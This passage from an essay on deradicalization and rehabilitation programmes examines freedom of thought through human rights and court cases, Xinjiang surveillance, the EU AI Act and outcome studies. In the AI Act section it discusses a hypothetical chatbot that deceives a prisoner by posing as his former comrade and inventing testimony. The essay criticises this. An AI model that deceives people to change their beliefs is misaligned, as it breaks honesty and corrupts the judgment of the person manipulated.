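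Shaheed lists "deradicalization" and "re-education" programmes among the ways some states reportedly coerce or punish thought they consider a threat to national security. He does not condemn all such programmes, but says states must make sure they do not amount to coercion. His examples are harsh and include reintegration centres in Sri Lanka and "rehabilitation camps" in Ethiopia, where political prisoners reportedly endured indoctrination and agonising physical exercise. A Special Rapporteur can only advise, and much of what Shaheed wrote relays what campaigners and scholars told him. He found only one case in which the Human Rights Committee may have ruled on freedom of thought itself, and it concerned a South Korean prisoner.

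### Kang v. Republic of Korea

Yong-Joo Kang opposed South Korea's military government in the 1980s. According to his account in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), he distributed pamphlets and dissident publications and visited North Korea illegally. Security agents arrested him in July 1985, held him incommunicado for 36 days and, he said, tortured him into confessing to espionage. A court sentenced him to life in prison.

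Prison officials then dealt with Kang under the "ideology conversion system", which offered prisoners better treatment if they changed their political opinions. They classed him as an unconverted communist, a description he rejected, so he was ineligible for the better treatment. He spent 13 years in solitary confinement. The parole committee had to examine whether a prisoner like him had "converted" his thought, and could ask him for a statement saying so. In 1992 he and 41 other political prisoners challenged the system in South Korea's Constitutional Court, which dismissed the petition because they had missed a 180-day deadline.

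By the time the Committee heard the case, Kang had been released under an amnesty. The government said that it had abolished the system in 1998 and now requested only an "oath of law-abidance". It said the oath was not compulsory, since 49 people convicted under the National Security Law had been released in August 1999 without taking it. It also called Kang a North Korean agent who had plotted to destroy an American cultural centre. Kang denied this and challenged the government to produce evidence.

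The Committee ruled for Kang. It called the system coercive because it was meant to alter an inmate's political opinion through "inducements of preferential treatment within prison and improved possibilities of parole". It also found that officials applied the system in a discriminatory way and that the government had not shown it was necessary for any permitted purpose. The Committee concluded that the system violated Kang's freedom of thought and his right to hold opinions without interference, each in conjunction with the right to equal treatment. It also held that so many years of solitary confinement, apparently only because of his presumed opinions, violated his dignity and the rule that prison should aim at reform and social rehabilitation.

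So withholding a benefit can be coercive. The Committee did not ask, as Nozick would have, whether better treatment was an offer or its absence a threat. Its reasoning counts against Martin's release deal and raises doubts about prisons that tie everyday comforts to deradicalization lessons, as Israeli prisons have done with Palestinian inmates, who could gain or lose family visits, phone calls and canteen purchases.

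The Committee's view of the oath is more awkward for modern programmes, many of which say they only want people to obey the law. It held that the oath preserved the coercive character of the old system. Kang objected that the authorities mainly asked security prisoners to take the oath, and that the law they had to promise to obey was itself incompatible with the Covenant. The Committee might well accept a promise to avoid violence if every prisoner were asked to make it.

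The Committee's reasoning also has a gap. If the right to hold an opinion is absolute, no reason for interfering with it can be good enough. Yet the Committee considered whether Korea had justified the system, as though the case concerned only the expression of beliefs. A government could take this to mean that interference might be justified in a more dangerous case. The facts were also extreme, so it is hard to infer how the Committee would view a small privilege offered to a man who had certainly bombed someone. In any case, the Committee cannot enforce its decisions.

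### Xinjiang

South Korean officials classified prisoners whom a court had already convicted. In Xinjiang, in north-west China, the police used software to pick people out of the general population, and the authorities sent many of them to re-education without a trial.

The software is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to SecurityWeek, it draws on facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers by their wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with it, and reverse-engineered the app to find out which behaviors it prompted them to investigate. These included avoiding one's own front door and using an unusual amount of electricity. The platform flagged people it rated as potential threats, and officials detained some of them and sent them to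 political education camps.

A leaked police bulletin, in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), gives figures for one week in June 2017. The IJOP platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" and criminally detained 706 (3%), a ratio of about 22 to 1. Officials checked the names first, but it is hard to believe that they looked closely at 24,000 cases in so short a time.

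The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. The Diplomat (2022) quotes its conclusion that there was "a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention" in the centres, at least from 2017 to 2019. Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees the office interviewed described ill-treatment, including beatings with electric batons. According to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang Uyghur* (2022), the office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* quotes the office's finding that the restrictions had a discriminatory component, as they often affected Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim communities.

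The assessment's most relevant criticism of Chinese law, quoted by The Atlas News, is that officials could place someone in a centre for any act they construed as terrorism or extremism, whether or not they also prosecuted him. The law did not make clear how long they could hold him, or how anyone would decide that he was "educated" enough to leave. C. S. Lewis warned about this kind of detention, which has no natural limit.

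China rejects the findings. It says its "de-radicalization efforts" follow the rule of law and that the charge of discrimination is groundless, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2022). It also accuses the UN office of exceeding its mandate and distorting Chinese laws, according to WorldECR's *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns* (2022). Twenty-six interviews are a small sample and may not represent everyone who passed through the centres. But China's appeal to the rule of law doesn't answer the complaint that the law gave detainees no way of knowing what they had to do to get out.

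### McKune v. Lile

Prison rehabilitation programmes that make life worse for those who refuse treatment are more common than camps like those in Xinjiang. The US Supreme Court considered one such programme in *McKune v. Lile* (2002).

Robert Lile was in a Kansas prison for rape and kidnapping. A few years before he was due for release, officials ordered him into a treatment programme for sex offenders. The programme required him to sign a form accepting responsibility for his crime, write out his whole sexual history, including uncharged offences, and take a lie-detector test on his answers. Kansas did not promise to keep what he wrote out of court. Lile had sworn at his trial that the woman consented, so an admission might also have exposed him to a perjury charge. He refused. Officials told him that refusing would mean a move to a maximum-security unit and cuts to his visits, prison earnings,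 canteen spending and access to television.

Lile relied on the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and lost five to four. Four of the majority, led by Justice Kennedy, thought that treatment served a proper purpose, that admitting the crime was a sensible first step, and that the penalties were ordinary features of prison life which did not lengthen his sentence or affect his parole. Justice O'Connor, the fifth, agreed only that these particular losses were too small to amount to compulsion, and made clear that she would view a longer prison term differently. The dissenters said the state was punishing a man for using a constitutional right, and could have offered him immunity.

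*McKune* is about confessing to facts, so it does not settle what a state may do to change a belief. But the American judges accepted that a prisoner could lose comforts for refusing, whereas in Kang's case the Committee objected to both better treatment and better parole prospects as inducements. O'Connor's deciding vote suggests that the limit is reached when a prisoner loses his freedom for refusing. If other judges extended this reasoning to deradicalization, an American prison could perhaps take away Martin's television for refusing to talk to a chatbot, but not keep him locked up longer. The promise of immunity would matter even more with a chatbot, because the chatbot could store every word he typed.

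### Chiles v. Salazar

In the cases so far, a prisoner or detainee objected to what the state was doing to him. The US Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) instead arose from a state's restriction on counsellors' attempts to change their clients. In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. The law defined this as any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, argued that the ban violated her freedom of speech. She said some of her clients come to her wanting to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel more at home in their bodies.

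On 31 March 2026 the Court ruled for her by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech and favoured one side of a debate, because she could help a gay client accept his orientation but not help one who wanted to change it. He wrote that her words were speech, not conduct, even when called "treatment". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test, rather than striking the law down altogether. It left alone the ban on physical methods, which Chiles had not challenged.

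Gorsuch pointed out that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, so on Colorado's reasoning a state could then have banned counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, replied that Chiles was treating children as a licensed professional. States have long regulated medical care, and she did not think they should lose that power when the care consists of talking. She also cited a broad medical consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. Bard (2026), in *Chiles v. Salazar*, likewise criticises the ruling as a threat to states' ability to protect children. The ruling may reach well beyond Colorado, since 23 states have such bans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026).

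Shaheed, defending the client's freedom of thought, had said that conversion practices do not work, do harm and could violate that freedom, whereas the Supreme Court was protecting the counsellor's freedom to speak. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Shaheed was concerned with coercion and the Court with conversations that clients had agreed to. This distinction is harder to apply to minors, since parents may strongly influence a 15-year-old's agreement.

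For AI, the ruling probably matters most to private companies. NetChoice, a technology industry group, reads it as a barrier to laws that forbid AI systems from making certain recommendations. The Court did not address AI, and it is still unclear how far a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech. If it does count, a state would have trouble banning chatbots that argue people into a lawful but extreme ideology while allowing chatbots that argue them out of it. In her concurring opinion, Justice Kagan thought that rules for counsellors might face a less strict test if they do not take sides. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose any attempt to change a person's values, in whatever direction, would seem to meet that condition.

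### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act takes this route in part, since its ban on manipulation applies whatever message the system delivers. Article 5, in force since February 2025, contains two relevant bans. The first applies to an AI system when all of these are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
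3. He therefore takes a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to him or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they don't hide or fake anything. As with the first ban, the system must aim to distort behaviour materially or have that effect, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

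The chatbot that posed as Martin's old comrade deceived him on purpose, and its made-up testimony probably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. But it led him to give up violence, which is hardly a significant harm. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission concludes that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not likely to cause significant harm, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The same reasoning could easily excuse the false comrade. To bring it under the ban, a lawyer would have to show a harm such as a breakdown when Martin learned the truth, or revenge by his former group. The philosophers' main complaint, that the deception corrupted his judgment, is not enough by itself.

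The second ban might protect someone in prison or on licence, if a court accepted being in prison or on licence as a "specific social situation". The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The guidelines leave out grievances and loneliness because anyone can experience them, though a system that exploits them could still fall under the first ban. This gap is unfortunate for deradicalization, where grievance and loneliness are obvious targets for a chatbot.

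Recital 29, in the preamble, says that the bans should not affect medical practice, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. This exception would be hard to apply to a deradicalization chatbot because most extremists are not mentally ill. A government that called their politics a disease to qualify for the exception would be doing what Lewis feared.

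Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. It exempts systems that the law authorises for preventing or investigating crime, and a police force might try to use this exemption for a false comrade. The Act does not apply to systems that states use only for national security, or to British programmes run in Britain.

A chatbot that only talks to Martin is probably not "high-risk" under the Act. One that helped the authorities assess his risk of reoffending would be, and its makers would have to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like this, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

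### Whether deradicalization infringes freedom of thought

Critics object to deradicalization programmes themselves, not only to their methods. In *De-radicalization and Counter-radicalization*, Pettinger (2017) argues that these programmes let governments decide which political and religious views are acceptable. He is especially worried about schemes for people who have committed no crime, and he thinks it is a serious mistake to treat ideology as the cause of terrorism. If he is right, the state is interfering with beliefs that the law protects absolutely, possibly without making the public safer.

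Defenders of these programmes usually reply, as Dean does, that the programmes target violence, not opinions as such. To maintain this distinction, Danish prison programmes forbid case managers to ask certain questions about a prisoner's political opinions. Defenders can add that freedom of thought has never included freedom from other people's arguments, so an official does not violate it by telling a prisoner that killing is wrong.

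This is a good defence of persuasion, but "aimed at violence" can describe either an act, such as storing weapons, or a belief, such as thinking that someone was right to use them. The belief is protected, however repellent it may be. The state may argue against it while Martin is willing to listen, and perhaps, as Duff thought, for some time after he no longer is. After Kang's case, it is much harder to defend making Martin's treatment or release depend on his giving up the belief.

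Parole is the difficult case, because a parole board has to estimate how dangerous the prisoner is, and his beliefs are part of the evidence. If he says he would store weapons again, the board can keep him in prison because of what he intends to do. If he says only that the killings were justified and that he will have no part in any more, keeping him in prison looks much like what South Korea did. A board could avoid this by judging him on his conduct alone and never seeing his counselling records, which would also give him less reason to lie to his counsellor. How much this would reduce public safety depends on whether people who give up such beliefs reoffend less.

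## Outcome studies of deradicalization and prison programmes

There is very little evidence on whether giving up a belief in political violence leads people to reoffend less. To find out, researchers would need to compare what two similar groups do after only one of them goes through a programme. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) searched for such studies in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a Campbell review, which is a type of systematic review with strict rules about which studies count. It covers case management, in which staff assess a person, plan around his needs and work through the plan with him until he leaves, much as they do in the British programme.

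The team searched for work published since 2000 in seven languages and found no experiments or strong quasi-experiments, the only designs it counted as evidence of effectiveness. A quasi-experiment compares participants with similar people who did not take part, but does not assign anyone at random.

Lewis and colleagues found 47 studies of how staff deliver the work. These suggest that it goes better when agencies cooperate, staff have the right training, and the practitioner suits the client and can win his trust. Seventeen studies identified too much emphasis on risk as an obstacle, and eight reported that counter-terrorism law might undermine rehabilitation. Sixteen examined how staff monitor progress, and Lewis and colleagues report limited agreement on how to interpret changes in a client. Horgan and Braddock had complained in 2010 that nobody agreed on what counted as success.

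There are good reasons for the lack of studies. Few people commit these offences, security services guard the data, and it is hard to defend withholding help from a dangerous person to create a comparison group. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the programmes fail.

Evidence on young people is almost as thin. In *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (December 2025), Lewis, Marsden and colleagues found 29 studies of work with people aged up to 19 outside the criminal justice system, but only one was strong enough to count as evidence of effectiveness. It compared at-risk young people who attended a group with others who also got individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those with the extra support. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10% reduction to a 96% reduction,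 and the reviewers judged the study at serious risk of bias.

A third review, *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, used looser inclusion criteria. It covers work with people already involved in extremism and included 17 studies out of 11,836. It concludes that deradicalization was harder to carry out, and on average less effective, than help with disengagement and social reintegration. Education, job training and social activities did better than religious education or online challenges to violent ideologies. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 gave similar results. This may discourage anyone who hopes a chatbot can argue people out of extremism, although most of the online projects predate today's chatbots. The reviewers warn that the underlying studies have substantial weaknesses, so the ranking could easily change.

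### Voluntary and mandated participation

Eleven studies in the 2024 Campbell review bear on whether compulsory programmes work better than voluntary ones, but Lewis and colleagues say the benefits of either approach remain unclear. A government would have an argument for compulsion if compulsory programmes worked much better. Practitioners seem to prefer voluntary work, but they also say that people who won't volunteer are hard to reach.

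Comparing the results of voluntary and compulsory programmes would not show whether compulsion changes how well they work. People who volunteer have often begun to change already, so they would probably do better than people who are required to attend, even if the sessions had no effect. A fair test would take equally willing people and require only some of them to attend, though it would be odd to compel people who were going to attend anyway.

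It is also unclear who counts as a volunteer. A prisoner may know that nobody will physically force him to attend a course, but also that the parole board will read about his refusal. All the programmes described below have some version of this problem, including those whose staff sincerely regard them as voluntary.

### The Healthy Identity Intervention

England's best-documented course for terrorism offenders is the Healthy Identity Intervention, the one-to-one programme that Dean described when it was still a pilot. Keane, Parkinson and colleagues (2023), in *The Healthy Identity Intervention (HII)*, describe it as voluntary and "not ideologically focused or intended to re-educate a set of beliefs or doctrine". It encourages people to reassess the beliefs and values that justified terrorism for them. Its listed methods include creating or strengthening the participant's disillusionment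 with his involvement in extremism, and helping him identify with other values, groups and relationships. A facilitator who does this is trying to change what he thinks of his cause, even though she is not teaching a doctrine.

The evaluation covered 65 men and five women who had finished the course between 2012 and 2019, in prison or on licence. About 91% were Islamist extremists. The researchers compared each person's records from the six months before the course with those from the six months after it, using three measures:

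- **The ERG22+**, a set of ratings by trained assessors. Ratings of engagement with extremism and of intent to offend both fell.
- **The Extremism Behavioural Indicator measure**, which the researchers designed for this study. They looked through risk assessments, prison and probation files and prison intelligence for 43 signs of involvement or withdrawal. Scores for intent and skills improved significantly. Those for disillusionment and identity did not.
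- **OASys reoffending scores**, which statisticians designed to predict further crime. These showed no significant change.

We can learn very little from the third result, because the scores depend largely on facts that no course can change, such as age at sentence, sex and previous convictions.

The second result is more interesting, because the course is supposed to change disillusionment and identity. Perhaps participants learned to plan and cope better but thought about their movement much as before, which would be closer to disengagement than to deradicalization. Or there may have been little room for improvement, since Keane and colleagues found that some people had begun to withdraw before their first assessment. A sample of 70 people may also have been too small to detect a modest change.

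The "intent" score combines attitudes that justify offending with readiness to commit another offence. The law treats beliefs very differently from plans, but a better score doesn't show which has changed.

The evaluation had no control group, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the course rather than from getting older or from the classes about ideology that many participants had also taken. The evaluators worked for the prison and probation service or its parent ministry. They call the findings indicative, which seems right. Hall, Kenyon and Carter (2025), in *Leaving Terrorism Behind*, set out the theory behind the course and say it still needs empirical validation.

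The researchers also read 30 reports that staff had written after the course. Twenty-nine recorded progress, often including disillusionment and a changed identity, the two areas in which the scores had shown no change. Women told staff that they now recognised women's rights and wanted freedoms that their families or communities had denied them, and this seems to have helped them break with people who had coerced them into extremism. This change in values extended well beyond their views on violence, and in their case it may have made them freer.

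### What ratings can hide

Twenty-nine good reports out of 30 is a remarkable record, but it would be rash to take it at face value. Suppose Martin takes the course in prison a year before his parole hearing. A psychologist then invites him to an interview for his second assessment. He knows that her rating will go to the people who manage his risk, and he has spent months learning how staff talk about identity, needs and commitment. He can use those words to describe a change whether or not he has changed. Some prisoners later say that they described changes they hadn't made.

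The psychologist knows that the participant has finished the course, so she may expect an improvement and record one that hasn't happened. If he says little, she has to guess whether he is hiding something or simply distrusts her, and she may miss a real change.

Using several kinds of record helps to some extent. The researchers used prison intelligence, and Martin has much less control over what an officer overhears on the wing than over what he says in an interview. But they also used the text of the assessments, so their measure was not independent of the assessors' opinions. The four people who coded the files agreed well with one another, which shows that they read the files in the same way, but not that the files were accurate about Martin.

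### The Sri Lankan programme for former Tamil Tigers

Counting new convictions would avoid some of these problems, but as the McCain Institute points out, reoffending rates measure only disengagement. They miss people who still support terrorism by legal means and people the police never catch. To learn whether participants' views have changed, researchers have to ask them. Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2018) did so in Sri Lanka for *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, which they call the first empirical assessment of a deradicalization programme there.

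The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority from 1983 until the army destroyed them in May 2009. The government then sent people it linked to the Tigers to rehabilitation centres. About 12,206 people went through the programme, according to a chapter in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe*.

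*The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper from the same team, explains the theory behind the research. It proposes that people turn to violence largely out of a need to matter, which it calls the quest for significance. Humiliation or failure triggers this need, and an extreme ideology offers a way to satisfy it. A programme can argue against the ideology directly, as the Saudi clerics do, or offer other ways to matter. The Sri Lankan programme mostly offered other ways to matter. It separated leaders from followers, provided art and yoga, and emphasized job training. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* also describes psychological counselling, classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and mentoring by successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars.

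The 2018 paper contains two studies. In the first, 490 former Tigers went through the full programme and 111 got a minimal version. Both groups answered questions at the start and end of the year, including five on support for violent extremism and eleven on shame, humiliation and insignificance. Extremism fell more in the full group than in the minimal group. In the second, the researchers compared 179 people who had left the programme with 144 Tamils who had never joined the uprising, and found the former detainees significantly less extreme. Former detainees who kept up ties with other former fighters were more extreme than those who did not.

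Few studies in this field have a comparison group, so this one deserves to be taken seriously. But people were not randomly assigned to the groups. In the 2014 paper, Kruglanski and colleagues say that their comparison group came from one facility and matched the others on many relevant characteristics. If the commander there was harsher, or release seemed further off, that could also explain why people in that group changed less. The paper also acknowledges funding from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Naval Research, though this need not have affected the results.

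Even a real effect might not carry over to other countries. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, accepts that there is good evidence of success in Sri Lanka but notes that this success followed the Tigers' total military defeat. Former fighters had no army to go back to, which made it much easier to offer them a new way to matter.

### Detention and abuse in the Sri Lankan centres

The detainees had not chosen to be there. Human Rights Watch's *Legal Limbo* (2010) says the government was holding at least 11,000 people, including more than 550 children, and had routinely violated their basic rights. Its sources included relatives, aid workers and human rights advocates. The International Commission of Jurists' *Beyond lawful constraints* (2010) describes thousands of people detained without charge or trial. It concludes that the "rehabilitation" regime amounted to arbitrary deprivation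 of liberty and denied them a fair trial.

According to Global Issues' *SRI LANKA* (2010), Major General Daya Ratnayake, who ran the programme for the government, said that the allegations were untrue and that detainees could see their families. An officer at the Welikanda centre, where armed soldiers stood guard day and night and decided who could leave, told the Taipei Times (2009) that it was "more like a school".

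According to IRIN's *Sri Lanka*, a report published by a humanitarian news service three years after the war, former fighters also had to choose between facing terrorism charges and completing a six-stage programme of up to two years in return for an amnesty. The Saudi programme offers much the same choice.

CGLJ's *UN Report Highlights Human Rights Violations in Sri Lanka* lists unlawful detention, torture and sexual violence among the abuses between 2002 and 2011 that the UN human rights office, OHCHR, attributed to government forces or the Tigers. Ilankai Tamil Sangam, a Tamil advocacy group, says in *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program* that the UN investigators named eight rehabilitation centres as places where abuses occurred and described sexual violence as "part of an institutional policy within the security forces". It also says that many detainees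 had only the slightest links to the Tigers. Officials had told people in the camps to come forward if they had spent "even a day" with the group. By the government's figures, only 1,351 detainees had been leaders or deeply involved in operations.

The Sangam makes three complaints about the research itself. Centre staff were present while detainees answered the questions. People in arbitrary detention may not have been able to consent meaningfully, and an honest answer could have incriminated them. The paper calls the researchers "unaffiliated" with the government, but public sources describe one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, as an adviser to the rehabilitation programme, and another, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, as having led it.

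The Sangam plainly has a side in this dispute, but its claims about how the research was done are specific and matter whoever makes them. The researchers' replies are rather general and don't answer the objection about staff in the room. The Sangam quotes the paper as saying only that some analysts doubt whether daily life in the centres was as comfortable as officials suggested, and another co-author, Jocelyn Bélanger, as saying that staff treated detainees with "dignity and respect". In an interview for Daily FT's *Addressing psychological needs vital*, Kruglanski called the programme "relatively successful", citing the difference between the full and minimal groups.

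### Why a lower score does not show a free change

A detainee's support for armed struggle could fall from five to two on a seven-point scale over the year for several reasons. He may have decided that the killing was wrong, or only that the struggle was hopeless, which was obvious by then. He may have grown fond of a mentor and adopted the mentor's opinions, which Kelman called identification. Or his views may not have changed, and he may have answered differently because an officer was present.

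The comparison group had also lost the war and was also in detention, so defeat and fear can't by themselves explain why the other group moved further. But a year of classes and mentoring would also teach people what the authorities hoped to hear. The second study has a similar weakness. The Sangam says that the authorities made many former detainees report regularly and visited their homes without warning, so the former detainees had more reason to sound moderate than neighbours who had never been detained. If many of them had barely belonged to the Tigers, or the Tigers had conscripted them, some may never have been very extreme.

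Even if every answer was sincere and the programme caused the whole difference, we still wouldn't know whether the change was free. Martin is also sincere at the end of the release deal, and a regime that beat its prisoners until they really believed what it wanted could get an excellent score. The comparison measures the effect of classes and mentors on people who were all detained. It doesn't show what those people would have concluded if they could have left.

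The theory behind the programme raises a further doubt. A mentor who shows a man that he can gain respect by running a garage gives him a good reason to run one, but not a reason to think that bombing civilians is wrong. If he stops needing the cause and his belief in it fades, he may have changed without considering whether the cause was just. That isn't necessarily sinister, because having somewhere else to go may be what makes it possible to think, as with Megan Phelps-Roper. But researchers can't tell from a survey whether a man was finally able to think or just lost interest, and the programme made its help part of a bargain over prosecution.

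Some people in the centres may have changed freely. Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) reports on Kopiga, whom the army placed in the mandatory programme after she was injured in the last days of the war. She learned first aid and studied for her A-levels. About 16 years after finishing, she credits the programme with helping her change her attitude towards civilians and find a decent job. Because she knows how the army treated her, this comes close to endorsement, and it is stronger evidence than anything she could have told a guard in 2010. But she is one person, speaking to a journalist in a country where former Tigers have had reason to be careful.

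Others are less content. Raja, a 34-year-old who had recently finished the programme when he spoke to IRIN, did not regret the loss of the Tigers, but he was short of money and wanted better support. *From Combatant to Civilian*, a Sri Lankan study ten years after the war, casts doubt on whether former fighters' return to their communities has succeeded.

### The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme

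Studies of ordinary prison programmes have two big advantages: they cover thousands of people, and they can count crimes instead of relying on what prisoners say. England's Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme is a sobering example. Officials accredited it in 1992, and for years it was the standard prison course for men who had committed sexual offences.

Men took the course in groups of eight, for about 180 hours in all. For much of its history, staff challenged the beliefs behind the men's offences, asked them for an account of the crime consistent with the victim's statement, and used exercises to increase their empathy for victims. So the course aimed to change the men's moral outlook as well as their habits.

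Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017), in *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, followed 2,562 men who started the course between 2000 and 2012, and 13,219 sex offenders who did not take it. The follow-up averaged 8.2 years. Using propensity score matching, they estimated how likely each man was to enter treatment from 87 facts in police, prison and probation records, then compared treated men with untreated men who had been about equally likely to enter it.

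In that time, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched group. For offences involving indecent images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%. The groups were similar on most other measures. The gap in sexual reoffending was 0.2 percentage points after two years, but 2.1 points among the men whom the researchers could follow for seven years.

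The course may have made some men worse. Until 2006 it admitted men at low risk of reoffending, and later research suggested that intensive programmes could harm such men. Alternatively, the treated men may have been more dangerous to begin with. When places were short, treatment managers gave weight to signs of sadism or a sexual preference for children. These interests predict reoffending, but the records capture them poorly.

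Mews and colleagues calculated that, for their data to be compatible with a course that cut sexual reoffending by two percentage points, an unrecorded difference like this would have to raise both the odds of entering treatment and the odds of reoffending by 122%. A factor that strong is possible but unlikely, because the other 87 factors would partly account for its effect.

Other differences between the groups could also matter. At least 8% of the comparison group attended a similar course in the community, but leaving them out hardly changed the result. The study counts only crimes that the police detected and proved, so if officers watched treated men more closely, those men would appear to reoffend more. The results also don't show whether the course itself was bad or staff delivered it badly. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign the course worked and some sign it did harm.

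Earlier results were more favourable. A study of men treated between 1992 and 1994 found that, after two years, their sexual reconviction rate was almost the same as a comparison group's (2.6% against 2.8%), but their rate for sexual and violent reconvictions combined was lower (4.6% against 8.1%). Designers have since dropped the empathy exercises and the requirement to give a matching account from many programmes, as it became clearer which factors predict sexual reoffending. A man could presumably satisfy his therapist on both and be no less likely to reoffend.

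The course always required consent. Yet treatment managers also considered whether a man on an indeterminate sentence had passed his minimum term and was being held up because he had not had treatment. He could refuse the course, but he might then stay in prison because he had not had a treatment that, on current evidence, didn't work.

### The Thinking Skills Programme

The Thinking Skills Programme is aimed much less at changing a prisoner's beliefs. Over 19 sessions (about 38 hours), it teaches people to solve problems, control their emotions, think about consequences and handle friends who lead them into crime. It also encourages "pro-social" attitudes, but most of the course would be useful to people whatever they believed.

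Brinn, Preston and colleagues (2023), in *An impact evaluation of the prison-based Thinking Skills Programme (TSP) on reoffending*, compared 20,293 participants with a matched group drawn from 375,647 other people. The results over two years look like this:

| | Men on the course | Matched men | Women on the course | Matched women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 46.5% | 48.2% | 42.6% | 44.2% (not significant) |
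| Average number of reoffences | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.43 |

For every 100 men who take the course, one or two fewer may reoffend, and the group may commit 20 to 30 fewer offences. Where prisons broadly kept to the design, the reduction in the reoffending rate was slightly larger, from 44.9% to 42.5%. Brinn and colleagues call these effects small, but a cheap course that prevents 20 offences per 100 men seems well worth running.

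The two evaluations concern different crimes and different people, and matching leaves both open to hidden differences such as motivation, so they can't show that teaching skills works and changing values doesn't. A two-year follow-up would also have been too short to reveal the trouble with the sex offender course, although general reoffending tends to show up sooner. Still, the Thinking Skills result suggests that a prison can reduce crime a little without first deciding what its prisoners ought to believe.

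### What outcome studies can say about legitimacy

If the right to hold a belief is absolute, no result of this kind could justify coercing someone to change it. But much of the pressure in these programmes is milder, such as a licence condition, a lost privilege or a poor report, and officials usually defend it on grounds of public safety. If a course doesn't reduce offending, the state has no safety gain to set against what it demands of people. The sex offender course had been running for about 25 years when its most thorough evaluation appeared, and in that time refusing it could count against a man. A panel of experts had accredited the course, but that was evidently not enough to establish that it worked.

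Outcome studies could also test the effect of compulsion. Researchers might offer a course to two groups, telling one that refusing carries no penalty and the other that it would affect their privileges, then follow everyone, including those who refused. The penalty would be hard to defend if both groups reoffended at about the same rate. If it reduced reoffending, officials would at least know by how much.

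Finding out whether a change is free takes different questions, but researchers can ask them in the same study. They could record what each person stood to lose by refusing and whether anyone who wanted to leave was able to. They could borrow Kelman's method and ask the same questions twice, once in an interview that officials will see and once anonymously, and treat the difference between the answers as a rough measure of how much people are performing. Some years after the state no longer has power over the participants, an independent interviewer could apply Christman's test by asking whether they endorse the change. This follow-up would miss people who refuse to be traced, who may well be the angriest.

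A prison officer who invites a man to join the Thinking Skills Programme can truthfully tell him that it seems to keep one or two men in a hundred from reoffending. Someone inviting him to a deradicalization course would have to say that nobody has measured its effect on reoffending well enough to give a number.

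## Interviews with people who stopped offending

Most people who commit crimes eventually stop, and often a rehabilitation course has little to do with it. Criminologists have asked them how it happened, usually by recording their life stories, and in a few projects have followed the same people for decades. We can't use these studies to work out how much crime a programme prevents, but they show what tends to happen to people's values when no official is trying to change them, which gives us something to compare the programmes with.

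### The Liverpool Desistance Study

In the mid-1990s Shadd Maruna, an American criminologist, spent nearly every day among former prisoners in Liverpool, including a month in a men's hostel. Each person he met introduced him to others, and he became known as "the crazy Yank who will pay you to talk about your life". He published the results in his book *Making Good* (2001).

*The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice* (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004) describes a study that compared people who had been trying to go straight for at least a year, after long criminal histories, with people who were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. The researchers tried to match the two groups. A typical member of either was about 30, had left school at 16 without qualifications, and had first gone to prison at 20. Each participant told his life story as if writing an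 autobiography. Two graduate students, who didn't know which group a speaker belonged to, then coded parts of the transcripts for themes such as excuses and a sense of control.

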